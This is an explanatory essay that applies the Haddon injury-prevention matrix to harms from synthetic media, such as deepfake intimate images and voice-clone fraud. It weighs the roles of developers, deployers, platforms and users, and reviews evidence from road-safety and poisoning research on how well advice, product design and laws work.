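# Who should prevent synthetic-media harms: the Haddon matrix applied to developers, deployers, platforms and users

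## The Haddon matrix and why injury researchers built it

The Haddon matrix is a table that injury researchers use to look for ways of preventing an injury or making it less severe. Its three rows cover the time before, during and after the harmful event. Its three columns cover the factors that combine to cause the harm: the person harmed, whatever does the damage, and the surroundings in which the two meet. William Haddon Jr., an American public health physician who in 1966 became the first head of the federal road safety bureau, developed the table for car crashes. Planners have since applied it to house fires and school violence, and *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* applies it to epidemics.

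The table suits harms that unfold in stages and that more than one party could interrupt. The harms people do with synthetic media (images, video or audio made or altered with generative AI) fit that description. People disagree over whether the victims or the companies whose products make and spread the material should prevent these harms. Haddon spent much of his career on a similar dispute about cars.

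### Energy as the agent of injury

For the first half of the twentieth century, most people, including public health officials, thought of injuries as accidents caused by bad luck, and so not much of a subject for science. Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues describe those decades as a prescientific era in *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care*, a history from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Epidemiologists already had a better model, the triad of host, agent and environment that they used to explain infectious disease. In malaria, the host is the infected person, the agent is the parasite, and the environment includes the standing water where mosquitoes breed. In 1949 the epidemiologist John Gordon pointed out that injuries follow much the same patterns as infections, including seasons, local outbreaks and social gradients, and proposed using the same triad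 to explain them.

Gordon, however, treated objects such as a loose board or a glass door as the agent of a household injury. Haddon argues in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that this was a mistake, because an agent in the strict sense is something without which that kind of damage cannot occur, and people often break bones without loose boards. In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson correctly identified the agent as energy, since a body suffers injury only through some exchange of energy, whether mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon independently reached nearly the same view three months later. He allowed for some awkward cases, since water and carbon monoxide injure by interfering with the body's normal energy exchange, and frostbite comes from a lack of heat.

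Haddon used the term "vehicle" for objects such as the board and the car, because they carry energy to the host as dirty water carries cholera. A living carrier, such as a biting dog, is a "vector". Peek-Asa and Hyder's textbook chapter *Injury prevention and control* gives the example of a stabbing, in which the attacker is the vector and the knife is the vehicle. The terms are useful in practice because they separate the energy from its carrier. Nobody can abolish kinetic energy, but a manufacturer can redesign a steering column so that less of it reaches the driver.

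Thinking in terms of energy also explains why a crash need not kill. Hugh De Haven, who had survived a plane crash as a pilot in the First World War, published a study in 1942 of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the outcome depended on how the body came to a stop and how much force it could stand, as well as the speed of impact. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, cite the researcher John Stapp, who was properly strapped in when he went from 632 miles an hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury, an average deceleration of about twenty times gravity.

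### Before, during and after the crash

Haddon's other step was to recognise that if people can survive violent crashes, preventing crashes is only part of the job. His late-1960s address, *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, sets out three phases. The pre-crash phase covers everything that makes a collision more or less likely, such as drink, bald tyres or a badly signed bend. The crash phase covers what determines whether anyone is injured in a collision, and how badly. The post-crash phase covers whether survivors of the collision stay alive, which depends on ambulances and hospitals.

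Some of Haddon's contemporaries objected that crashes were too rare to design cars around. Haddon replied that at least one car in five would at some point injure an occupant against its own interior, and about one in thirty would hit a pedestrian hard enough to injure or kill. At those rates crashes are foreseeable, and a manufacturer that ignores them has chosen to do so. Haddon's favourite example was the rigid steering shaft, which for seventy years had pointed "like a spear" at the driver's chest. An energy-absorbing column prevents no collisions, but early research suggested that it was cutting driver deaths and injuries by 70 to 80 per cent. The size of the effect deserves some caution, because the estimate was preliminary and Haddon was running the programme that had made such columns mandatory.

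Haddon combined the phases and the triad in *The changing approach to the epidemiology, prevention, and amelioration of trauma* (1968), one of the papers Haddon's 1980 article cites for the matrix. Later works often date the matrix to 1970, the year of a different Haddon paper, "On the Escape of Tigers".

The entries below apply the matrix to a single crash, in which a driver who has been drinking misses a bend on a country road late at night, leaves the tarmac and hits a utility pole. They adapt the matrices for crashes in general by Peek-Asa and Hyder and by Juillard and Miller in *Injury Prevention*, a teaching text for surgeons.

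| | Host (the driver) | Agent and its vehicle (energy, the car) | Environment (road, services, rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Drinks less, or takes a taxi | Sound brakes, tyres and headlights | Clear signs at the bend, a lower speed limit, police checks for drink-driving |
| Event | Wears a seat belt | Airbag, collapsible steering column, a cabin that keeps its shape | A guard rail, or a pole that snaps on impact |
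| Post-event | General health; control of bleeding | A fuel tank that does not leak, an automatic signal giving the car's location | Trained ambulance crews, a trauma hospital within reach, rehabilitation |

A measure belongs in the row for the phase when it takes effect, not when it is installed. The factory fits an airbag years before a crash, but the airbag goes in the event row because it works during the crash. Specialists sometimes disagree about placement, though the differences matter little. Juillard and Miller list seat-belt use before the crash, while Peek-Asa and Hyder list it during.

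More importantly, the columns name what has to change, not who has to change it. The driver cannot redesign the steering column and the car maker cannot move the pole, but a legislature can influence every column of the matrix, including the driver's. Runyan and Baker, in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, a commentary on Haddon's work, stress that several kinds of people can carry out a countermeasure, and that engineers or policymakers are often better suited to it than health educators. Who ought to act therefore has to be decided on grounds outside the matrix.

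### Ten strategies

Haddon was not entirely satisfied with the matrix and thought another device, a list of ten general strategies, in many respects better. "On the Escape of Tigers" gave the first mature version, for energy alone. By 1980 Haddon had widened the list to cover hazards of every kind, including weapons and governments that wage war. The extension is what allows anyone to use the scheme for deliberate harm as well as mishaps. In shortened form, with examples mostly from the Haddon article of 1980, the ten are:

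1. Never create the hazard (produce no plutonium).
2. Create less of it (take lead out of paint, build slower cars).
3. Keep an existing hazard from escaping (pasteurise milk, bolt the mine roof).
4. Slow its release or change where it goes (brakes, shutoff valves).
5. Keep people away from it in time or space (a footbridge over a road).
6. Put a physical barrier in between (surgical gloves, childproof caps).
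7. Alter the hazard so that it does less damage (the pole that snaps).
8. Make people or buildings tougher (vaccines, earthquake-proofing).
9. Start countering the damage quickly (dig out the trapped miners).
10. Repair and rehabilitate (surgery, physiotherapy).

Juillard and Miller assign the first three to the pre-event phase, the next five to the event and the last two to the aftermath. Runyan and Baker particularly value the top of the list because it makes planners ask whether a dangerous product needs to exist at all. Campaigns tend to skip that question and teach people to live with the product.

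### Active and passive protection

Most of the ten strategies can work without any effort from the person in danger. Active protection works only if the person at risk does something, usually every time, while passive protection works regardless. Haddon had been making this distinction since the early 1960s. Baker and Haddon illustrate it with drinking water, which a city can purify for everybody or leave each household to boil. In a car, the seat belt is active and the airbag passive. Some devices fall between the two, such as the system in mid-1970s American cars that kept the car from starting until the people in front had handled their belts.

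Haddon argued that passive measures should have priority because public health agencies had consistently found them more effective. For more than twelve years, American car makers fought rules requiring automatic crash protection, arguing in part that motorists were responsible for safety. Haddon thought this amounted to blaming the victim, and compared it to fighting polio by changing children's behaviour instead of vaccinating them. He still saw a place for measures aimed at individuals, such as advice and training, provided they were judged like any others by how far they reduced damage across society.

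Passive protection is passive only for the person at risk. Somebody still has to design the airbag, pay for it and take responsibility when it fails. Switching from active to passive protection therefore shifts work and cost from one party to another, which is a large part of why the parties fight over it.

### Choosing among the cells

A full matrix can be very long. *Extending classic Haddon's matrix for road safety promotion* (Derakhshani, Sadeghi-Bazarghani and colleagues, 2019) lists 467 contributing factors from 57 articles on road injuries, or 76 after duplicates were merged. Of those 76, 41 belonged to the pre-event phase. A count of factors doesn't measure how much good anyone could do by changing them, so this total doesn't justify putting more than half the effort into that phase. Haddon similarly warned that neither the matrix nor the ten strategies supply "a formula or guide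 for action in specific cases".

Baker and Haddon point out that the biggest cause of a harm need not be the best place to intervene. Alcohol is involved in many fatal crashes, but a good guard rail saves drunk drivers, novices and drivers whose brakes have failed, and nobody first has to establish which of them is driving. Baker and Haddon also argue that a measure that saves one life is not worth its price if the same money spent elsewhere would save two.

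In 1998, Carol Runyan, an injury researcher at the University of North Carolina, turned such considerations into a procedure by adding a third dimension to the matrix, a set of criteria for judging what the cells contain. Five of these criteria come up often in arguments about synthetic media.

- Effectiveness is how well a measure works in practice, which may be a good deal worse than in a controlled trial.
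- Cost includes the question of who pays: the potential victim, the taxpayer or the manufacturer. Doing nothing also has a cost, and it belongs in the comparison.
- Freedom is what a measure stops people from doing. A helmet law restricts motorcyclists, and a rule on fireproof nightwear restricts clothing firms. Sometimes one group's freedom comes at the expense of another's.
- Equity can mean treating everyone alike, as a childproof-cap rule does, or giving more help to those at greater risk, as when a city hands out free smoke detectors in poor districts.
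- Feasibility asks whether the technology exists, whether the politics allow it and whether the responsible body has the staff and money. Runyan advises leaving this until last, because planners who start with it throw out good ideas too soon.

Runyan also suggests asking whether a measure stigmatises people and whether the community affected wants it. The planner chooses the criteria, gives each a weight, scores every measure on them and adds up the weighted scores. In one example, Runyan compares two ways of reducing deaths from cigarette fires: free smoke detectors for poor households, or a law requiring cigarettes that put themselves out.

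Suppose the cigarette law scores 5 for effectiveness and 2 for freedom, and the detectors score 3 and 4. If effectiveness carries 70 per cent of the weight and freedom 30, the law has the higher total, 4.1 to 3.3. If the weights are swapped, the detectors have the higher total, 3.7 to 2.9, even though the evidence is the same. People can use this procedure to find out whether they disagree about values or about facts, but it cannot settle a disagreement about values.

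### Synthetic media: the harms and the parties

A deepfake is synthetic media that convincingly shows a real person. Four kinds of harm account for most of the concern. Nonconsensual intimate imagery is sexual or nude images of someone, real or fake, that are made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material can now also be synthetic, made by starting from a real child's photograph or by generating the whole scene. In impersonation fraud, a criminal imitates the face or voice of a relative, employer or official to obtain money or information. Political deception uses invented footage or speech to mislead the public about a candidate, government or event.

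The person in the host column depends on the type of harm. Intimate and abusive images injure the person they depict, and can do so even when every viewer knows they are fake. Fraud and political deception harm the person who believes them, and may also harm the person whose face or voice was copied.

Four parties could help prevent synthetic-media harms. A developer trains or releases a model. A deployer offers or uses an AI system in its own activity, for example by running a photo app on a model that another company built. A platform hosts or spreads what other people post. A user operates the generator, and becomes an offender by making or sharing abusive material. These categories describe what people and firms do, and statutes sometimes define them differently. In EU law, for example, the "provider" of a system may be a different company from the one that trained the model.

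One company often fills several of these roles. For example, a firm might train an image model, build it into a chat assistant and own the social network where people post the results. Suppose a teenager gives the assistant a classmate's photograph, asks for a nude version and posts it. As developer, the firm could have trained the model to be bad at making such images. As deployer, it could have blocked the request, and as platform it could have stopped the upload or taken the picture down within minutes. If the teenager had instead used a small photo app running on someone else's model and posted the picture to a third company's network, three separate firms would have been responsible for these steps, and each could have said that the other two were better placed to act.

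## The matrix filled in for synthetic media

Suppose a woman's portrait appears on her employer's website. A colleague copies it, runs it through a nudify service (an app, site or bot that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude) and posts the result in a social-network group that many of their co-workers read. She finds out two days later, when a friend sends her a screenshot.

There appears to be no published Haddon matrix for a case like this, or for abuse through phones and networks in general. The closest is in a Leiden University master's thesis. *Lessons learned from 130-year of car and road traffic safety* (Kasbergen, 2020) replaces the car with the digital device and looks for ways to prevent physical harm, such as the two deaths that Dutch media linked to an outage of the emergency telephone number in 2019. In Kasbergen's matrix, the person at risk is the device's user. The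 woman in the portrait never used the nudify service, so Kasbergen's entries do not carry over. The table below is therefore original, and others could reasonably fill some of its cells differently.

The woman is the host. The agent column covers the picture and what brings it to its audience, which in Haddon's terms are a vehicle (the service that generates it) and a vector (the colleague). The environment includes the social network, the app stores, the employer, the law and what people at the office consider acceptable. The event phase starts when the service produces the picture and ends when someone other than the colleague first sees it, which may take only seconds. The brackets name the party able to take each measure. They don't show whether that party has a duty to take it or how well the measure works.

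| | Host (the woman) | Agent (the picture, the generator, the colleague) | Environment (services, markets, laws, norms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Keeping the portrait off public pages (the woman, or the employer that published it) | A model that draws nudity badly because its training data held none (developer); refusing requests to undress a photograph (deployer) | Keeping nudify apps out of the app store (the store's operator); a law against making such pictures (legislature) |
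| Event | Almost nothing, since she does not know that the picture exists | A filter that discards a nude output before the user receives it (deployer); thinking better of posting it (user) | Scanning the upload and holding back a suspected nude for review (platform) |
| Post-event | Reporting the picture and keeping evidence (the woman); counselling and legal help (support services) | Account records that show who made it (deployer); deleting the remaining copies, if need be on a court's order (user) | Fast removal, and hash matching to stop re-uploads (platform); discipline at work (employer) |

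Hash matching, in the last cell, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive files. The review *Digital violence against women and children* (2026) would add bystanders to that cell. Co-workers who saw the post on the first morning could have reported it a day and a half before the woman heard of it.

The host column is the weakest of the three. The woman's one preventive measure requires her to give up something ordinary, and even if she follows it fully, she could still appear in someone else's photo of an office party. She can do nothing during the event. Her own measures are all active protection, while those available to the developer, the deployer and the platform are mostly passive from her point of view.

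Some of the other cells would be empty if the story were slightly different. If the colleague had downloaded an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can copy, run and alter) and used it on a home computer, he would have been his own deployer. Nobody would have refused his request, filtered the output or kept account records, and the app store would have had nothing to remove. The remaining safeguards would have been the law, the woman's own caution and the developer's choice of training data, which a determined user can partly undo by training the model further. If he had sent the picture through an end-to-end encrypted chat, the company running it could not have checked the picture on its servers and would have depended on someone in the group to report it.

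### When the victim is the person deceived

In a second invented case, a caller clones a daughter's voice from clips she posted online and phones her father. The caller cries in her voice and says she has had an accident and needs money within the hour. The father is the host in this case, because he believes the voice and loses the money.

The middle cell of the host column is almost empty for the woman in the portrait, but the father has options there because he takes part in the event while it happens. He can hang up and call his daughter's own number, or ask for a word that the family agreed on beforehand. These measures are about as active as protection gets, since he has to remember them while frightened and rushed by a story the caller chose for that purpose.

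The fraud depends on the father believing the voice is real, so an audible notice that it is synthetic would defeat it. A similar notice on the fake nude might protect the woman from a rumour, but much of the injury would remain.

The environment column includes other parties here because no social network hosts the call. A telephone company might flag a forged number, and a bank can delay an unusual payment or try to recall one that has gone through. Remedies in the post-event row are more promising, at least on paper, because a refund can cover most of a financial loss, while nothing comparable exists for a picture that the whole office has seen.

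The daughter is in an odd position, because keeping recordings of herself off the internet is a precaution for somebody else's benefit. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) meets the same difficulty in sorting 35 reported incidents involving speech generators between 2019 and 2023. It separates people who are the subject of a generated voice, people who interact with it, people who suffer because of it, and people whom such systems exclude. The daughter is a subject, while the father both interacts with the voice and suffers because of it.

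In "swatting", those roles fall to different people. An anonymous caller uses a synthetic voice to send armed police to an innocent person's home. The police interact with the voice, but the household suffers the harm. Hutiri and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the deceived officers count as affected or responsible. A planner can still draw a matrix for the household and treat the police as part of what reaches it. The planner might then add a procedure for checking anonymous calls before officers force a door, which would not be in a fraud matrix.

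Political deception is even harder to fit into the host column, because the hosts may be thousands of voters, each slightly misled, together with the politician whose face or voice the offender copied. The event has no single end point, and a measure that protects the politician's reputation, such as a quick public denial, may never reach the voters who saw the video.

### Where to put the attacker

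Both invented cases place the offender in the agent column, beside the tool. Not all injury researchers do this in their matrices for deliberate violence, and where they put the offender affects which measures they list.

Carol Runyan, whose criteria for choosing among measures appeared earlier, drew a matrix for assaults at work. It circulates as a teaching handout from the Northwest Portland Area Indian Health Board (NPAIHB), *Haddon Matrix Applied to the Problem of Workplace Violence*. The victim is the host, and "Weapons & Assailant" share the agent column. Some entries in that column change the weapon, by making it harder to conceal or limiting the rounds it fires, while others deal with the person, through anger-management classes for clients or closer oversight of volatile employees.

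Richmond and Foman's *Firearm Violence* (2019) defines the host as the "shooter and/or victim" and keeps the agent column for the gun. This definition suits suicide, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of American firearm deaths, because the shooter is also the victim. In their matrix for shootings between people, though, the host cells mostly contain advice for someone who might get shot: avoid walking alone at night in high-crime areas, drink less, withdraw from an escalating conflict. Background checks on buyers are in the agent column. Richmond and Foman also report that teaching children to stay away from guns does not work, and conclude that adults have to make the surroundings safe.

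Following Haddon's physics, Hargarten, Lerner and colleagues (2018), in *Gun Violence*, treat the bullet's kinetic energy as the agent and the gun as its carrier. They want to answer the slogan that people, rather than guns, kill people, and their model leads them towards changes in product design, such as smaller magazines, slower rates of fire and "smart" guns that work only for the owner. They accept that researchers need to understand better why someone pulls a trigger, but the shooter has no obvious place in the chain from gun to wound.

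Each version can be applied to the fake nude. Putting offenders and victims together in the host column tends to produce warnings about posting photographs. The version from Hargarten et al. would focus on the generator and the companies behind it, and largely leave out the colleague who used it. The table above uses Runyan's arrangement because it covers both. Its drawback is that one cell then contains jobs for quite different parties, since a software company can change the generator, but only a court, an employer or the man's own conscience is likely to change how he uses it.

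### Where the comparison with injury strains

Henry Xiang (2021), in *Infobugs*, an editorial in *Injury Prevention*, argues that the matrix is dated, because Haddon devised it before the internet and Runyan extended it before social media. (A different Xiang co-wrote *Not My Voice!*.) Xiang wants to treat messages, images and data as agents, "infobugs" that pass from person to person as microbes do. Their effect would depend on how harmful the message is and how much of it people see (the dose). Phones, websites and social networks would be the vectors, and the matrix would gain a "virtual environment" alongside the physical and social ones.

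The virtual environment is easy to accept. It makes up most of the environment column in the table above, so the matrix does have room for it. The infection model is less secure, because it is an untested two-page proposal and fits some of the harms much better than others. A voter who believes an invented speech has, in a sense, been infected, but the woman in the portrait is hurt because other people look at the picture, even if she never opens the file. Dose is also a poor guide to her injury, because one viewer who is her manager may do more damage than a thousand strangers.

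Xiang also suggests analysing the binary code of an infobug as geneticists sequence DNA. Hash matching does something similar when it recognises a known file. But the harm comes from what people see in a picture, and a second fake generated from the same portrait can do the same harm while being a new file that hash matching would not recognise.

A larger difference is that offenders, unlike physical energy, make choices and can look for ways around a barrier. Criminologists have theories that account for these choices. Routine activity theory holds that a crime happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target meet without a capable guardian. *Rational choice and situational convergence*, a 2026 paper on the online victimisation of adolescents, combines this theory with the idea that offenders choose targets by weighing benefits against drawbacks. In Taiwan, *The Enforcement of Intimate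 Image Offences and the Effectiveness of Victim Services* (2026) also combines it with an account of how victims' digital habits expose them to abuse. These theories describe the offender better than a Haddon matrix can, though a planner who focuses on victims' habits will soon return to filling the host column with advice for potential victims.

Prevention is harder to measure when offenders can switch to another service. Suppose a hundred people try to make a fake nude with one service, and the service starts refusing ninety of them. If fifty of the ninety succeed elsewhere, the refusals have prevented forty pictures, but a test of that service alone would still count ninety. Car makers did not have this problem with the collapsible steering column, because protecting a driver in one car does not shift the injury to another car. Offenders can also learn, so a filter that works this year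 may fail next year against the same sort of request.

Because perpetrators choose to cause harm, they can also be dissuaded. Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in Australia and examined the perpetrators' motives and how they justified or played down their actions. People with motives and excuses can fear punishment, feel ashamed or lose interest when a task becomes awkward. The colleague acting on a whim may well give up after one refusal, whereas someone who sells sexualized deepfakes probably will not. The matrix for deliberate harm can therefore include measures that deter the source of the harm, which the matrix for crashes cannot because the source there is kinetic energy.

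The matrix's three phases also fit the picture less well than they fit a crash. A crash ends, but someone in the office group may have saved the picture and may post it again after the woman has changed jobs, starting a new event phase while she is still recovering from the first. The three rows therefore describe a single posting, not her whole experience. Haddon's ninth strategy, starting to counter the damage quickly, becomes an ongoing task. Hash matching is hard to place in one row because it cleans up after one posting and prevents the next. The voice call is closer to a crash, since the loss is complete once the money has gone, although the thieves may try the same father again.

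Cars and generators both have lawful uses, but safety measures can burden innocent users of generators more. A collapsible steering column costs a careful driver only a little money. A voice service that refused to copy any voice would protect the father, but it would also shut out a patient who is about to lose the ability to speak and wants to keep a recognisable voice. *A cyber-risk framework for coordination of the prevention and preservation of behaviours* (Parkin and Chua, 2022) observes that people who deploy security controls seldom consider the effect on legitimate users, who are often the people they mean to protect. Haddon's first strategy, never creating the hazard, is therefore hard to defend for a general image or voice model, but much easier to defend for a product whose only function is to undress people in photographs.

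### Who causes the harm and who suffers it

A car's driver benefits from the journey and bears much of the risk. With synthetic media, the benefit and the risk usually fall to different people, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). The woman in the portrait is therefore more like a pedestrian hit by a car than like its driver. The study, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 499 incidents from two public databases, more than any other hand-coded study discussed here. Two researchers recorded what harm each incident did, who suffered it, and which human or technical failures contributed. Most of the incidents harmed people who had never chosen to deal with the system. The largest group of harms, mostly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness, fell on outsiders in all but one case.

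Malicious use was the most common failure, present in 198 of the 499 incidents, and it led for every kind of output except text, where false statements by chatbots were more common. Failed safety guardrails appeared in only 13 incidents. Li and colleagues recorded the failure closest to the harm, and a person who types a request is nearly always closer to it than a company that chose its training data two years earlier. Under the same rule, nearly every car crash would be attributed to the driver. It is therefore unsafe to infer from these counts that users are the problem and developers hardly matter. Li and colleagues also warn that guardrail failures may go unreported because outsiders rarely learn what happened inside a company.

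Their recommendations lean towards non-technical measures, including public disclosure and teaching people about AI. Haddon would have asked whom the teaching protects. Lessons might help the father recognise a cloned voice, but they would help the woman only if they reached her colleague and persuaded him.

### How common the harms are

Li and colleagues coded 108 of the same 499 incidents as impersonation or identity theft, 95 as political manipulation, 52 as financial loss and 46 as sexualisation. These counts overlap because one incident could involve two harms, and they include incidents involving text generators. They also cover only what journalists and volunteers reported to a database, which differs from what happened. A faked politician makes the news, as does a company that loses a fortune to an imitation of its chief executive, but the woman in the portrait may tell nobody except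 her employer. Li and colleagues say that the public record may overstate deepfake impersonation because it is sensational and easy to grasp. The gap between 108 and 46 therefore does not show that impersonation is more than twice as common as sexual imagery.

Intimate imagery ranks much higher in a different source of data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) classified 18 months of Reddit posts about AI harms. Among posts about false and manipulative outputs, deepfake abuse was the largest category, and most of those posts concerned intimate images made without consent. Reddit users write about what frightens or angers them, and one case can prompt many posts, so the counts measure concern rather than how often the harm occurs. They are still a useful check on the incident databases, because people can post anonymously about things they would never tell a reporter.

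*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving minors and coded 316, or about 24 per cent, as sexualisation, meaning sexual depictions of minors that someone generated or altered with AI. It coded 79 as compulsive use. One sexualisation incident may involve a single picture or pictures of children across a whole school, so the count of 316 does not show how many children were involved.

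Much larger numbers circulate, but they cover all online abuse, most of which does not require a generator. More than 300 million children a year report at least one technology-facilitated harm, according to *Implementing a Public Health Approach to Prevent Technology-Facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation* (2026), a briefing from Childlight, a child safety institute at the University of Edinburgh. The briefing also estimates that 9.1 per cent of people say someone sexually extorted them online during childhood. These estimates come from surveys, so they count children's own accounts.

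Official reports are a separate measure. Save the Children's *As child sexual abuse increases due to evolving technologies* (2026) cites European Commission figures of one million reports of online child sexual abuse worldwide in 2010 and more than 23 million heading into 2026. Reports increase when companies search harder, and one widely shared file can generate many of them, so they don't show how many children or images are involved. The growth also started long before anyone could make a convincing fake on a phone, so the total cannot be used to estimate how much generative AI has added.

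None of these figures is a rate. To tell whether a measure is working, a planner needs to know how many people were exposed and how many were harmed, both before and after it was introduced. Road safety researchers, for example, divide deaths by miles driven. Incident databases cannot provide the numbers of people exposed and harmed, and a rising count may reflect only better reporting.

### Treating online abuse as a public health problem

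Charities and research institutes that work on child abuse have reached a position close to Haddon's, though they don't use a matrix. In July 2026, Save the Children called for a "public health approach" to online sexual abuse. It wants governments to treat the harm as a preventable problem for society as a whole, rather than treating each case only as a crime to deal with afterwards. In the matrix, that means moving effort up from the bottom row. The charity asks technology companies to assess risks and design for safety, and it supports laws that oblige them to look for abuse material. Mandatory detection is the most contentious of these measures because companies would have to examine the private messages of people who have done nothing wrong, a drawback that belongs under Runyan's heading of freedom.

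Childlight also asks why the environment column looks as it does. Researchers on tobacco, alcohol and gambling study the "commercial determinants" of harm, meaning the ways in which business models, product design and lobbying contribute to it. They have found that companies in those industries stress individual responsibility, offer education as the main remedy and describe harm as confined to a small minority of customers. Childlight sees similar patterns in debates about online safety, and American car makers in Haddon's day also stressed the individual responsibility of motorists. Advice to the public is not in itself a sign of industry influence, and Li and colleagues based their recommendation of AI literacy on their own incident data.

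Childlight would have governments use the tools they have already used on those industries, such as regulation, taxes and levies, public purchasing rules, and research money that does not come from the companies concerned. Independent research money matters for the counts above because Childlight estimates that about 80 per cent of the organisations that collect, analyse and report global data on child sexual abuse material receive money from technology companies, directly or indirectly. Childlight does not criticise their work, and many of them run essential services. Still, the firms on which a legislature might place the duty help pay for much of the evidence it would use.

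## How well advice to potential victims works, and why

The woman in the portrait and the father on the phone could have protected themselves only by following advice, such as keeping pictures offline or ringing the daughter back. Injury researchers have tested this kind of advice for more than fifty years, mostly on drivers, and a few of the tests were very good.

### Persuading drivers to wear seat belts

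From January 1968, American rules required seat belts in every new car, but most drivers did not wear them. A National Academies account cites an observational survey of cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years, in which 9 to 16 per cent of drivers wore only the lap belt and 1 to 6 per cent wore both lap and shoulder belts.

Leon Robertson and colleagues tested whether television could get more drivers to wear seat belts, and published the result in 1974. They first surveyed drivers they had seen with and without belts to learn how the two groups differed. Then they ran an intensive campaign in a town with two separate television cables, which marketing researchers had set up to compare advertisements. Only households on one cable saw the belt messages. Independent judges rated the advertisements outstanding, but drivers from the two sets of households wore belts at about the same rate, with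 no significant difference. Both groups lived in the same town, with the same roads, police and news, so little else could have hidden an effect.

Some campaigns have done slightly better. Williams's *Education and driver training* describes an intensive Greek programme that raised seat-belt use from 5 per cent to 10 per cent at a cost of about three million dollars. Researchers measured the gain immediately after the programme, and Williams expects it faded.

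The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial of text messages. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, recruited 218 young adults who admitted that they did not always buckle up. After six weeks of automated messages, 41 per cent said they now always did, against 20 per cent of the control group. Robertson's team had watched the cars, but this trial relied on participants' own reports, collected just as the programme ended, when the reminders were still fresh. Even so, it gives some reason to think that frequent personal prompts can increase seat-belt use where broadcasts cannot.

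### Teaching people to drive safely

Driver education requires more effort from its audience than a television advertisement does, and gives them more instruction. Three randomised trials in the early 1980s, with 17,965 students in total, compared school driver education with none. In the American trial, in DeKalb County, Georgia, 87 per cent of students who took the course went on to get a licence, against 84.3 per cent of those who did not. That is 27 extra teenage drivers for every thousand students, so the course would add crashes unless it made each driver safer. Williams reports that students who took the county's most advanced course did better on a road test than the others, but that the highest scorers later had more crashes.

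Driving courses for people who already have a licence have no better record. Ker, Roberts and colleagues, in *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, pooled trials that covered close to 300,000 participants for some outcomes, enough to rule out even a modest benefit that a small trial might miss.

Lessons can also do harm. After a cycling course in Australian schools, 36 per cent of the children who took it had crashes, compared with 25 per cent of those who did not, perhaps because it made them bolder. Training in skid control has also raised crash rates, particularly among young men. Williams also cites a review of 14 randomised trials of road-safety lessons for child pedestrians. Some of the lessons improved what children knew and how they crossed the road, but the reviewers found no evidence that they prevented injuries. Because knowledge is easy to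 test at the end of a course, evaluations may report gains in knowledge as gains in safety.

### Changing the bottle and the window

Childhood poisoning is a useful comparison because the ways to prevent it demand different amounts of effort from parents. The National Academies' *Prevention of Injury*, a chapter of a 1985 report on American injury research, ranks them. Manufacturers can put so little of a drug in each container that a child who swallows all of it will survive, which requires nothing of parents. A childproof cap works only if someone closes it. Telling parents to lock the cabinet after every use works worst. Even families whose child had already been poisoned seldom took precautions.

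Child-resistant packaging became compulsory for American prescription drugs in 1974. Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, compiled yearly death rates for children under five from 1964 to 1992 and used a regression to estimate how much of the later decline the packaging explained. The Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) gives the result as a 45 per cent fall in deaths, or about 460 lives saved. The rule applied to the whole country at once, so Rodgers had no comparison group, which makes the design weaker than that of the cable experiment. But Rodgers measured deaths over nearly two decades and found a large effect.

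Packaging protects a child only while the pills are inside it. Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues questioned 4,496 callers to five American poison centres in 2017 for *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*. In just over half of the cases involving prescription drugs, someone had already taken the medicine out of its original package. Adults who had moved pills to another container had usually put them in a weekly pill organiser, and grandparents mostly moved them to help remember their doses. People will work around a safeguard that gets in the way of something they need to do, even when they don't mean to defeat it.

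Airbags complicate the case for passive protection in another way. *Reviews of Evidence Regarding Interventions to Increase the Use of Safety Belts* (Dinh-Zarr, Sleet and colleagues, 2001) reports that an airbag alone cuts the risk of death by about 10 per cent, while a lap and shoulder belt cuts it by about 45 per cent in a car. In 1983, when 14 per cent of Americans wore belts, belts lowered the average person's risk by roughly 6 per cent (14 per cent of 45), which is less than airbags would have achieved without anyone having to act. Belts overtake airbags once about 22 per cent of people wear them. At the 71 per cent recorded in 2000, the reduction is about 32 per cent. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of belts, since they assume that wearers and non-wearers drive equally well. Still, an active measure can beat a passive one if enough people use it, though advertising had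 not got enough people to do so.

### Laws, and advice that comes with equipment

Laws did increase seat-belt use. Dinh-Zarr and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of American seat-belt laws and found that the typical law raised observed use by 33 percentage points. Britain's 1983 law raised it from 40 per cent to over 90. People still had to buckle up on every trip, but police could now fine anyone they saw without a belt. Use was higher in American states where officers could stop a car for a belt violation alone than in states where they needed another reason.

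After seat-belt laws, deaths fell by a median of 9 per cent. If belts cut a wearer's risk by 45 per cent and another third of occupants put them on, deaths should fall by around 15 per cent. Science Serving Society's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991), a book chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, attributes most of the shortfall to the order in which people comply. Careful drivers buckle up first, so each new group of wearers is riskier than the last. Evans estimated from Michigan and national records that unbelted drivers were 53 per cent more likely to crash than belted ones. On his model, a law that raises use from 20 to 40 per cent cuts deaths among the people it covers by 6.7 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent if all drivers were equally careful.

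The same sorting is likely wherever protection is voluntary. For example, people who sign up for a course on voice scams probably already check their calls.

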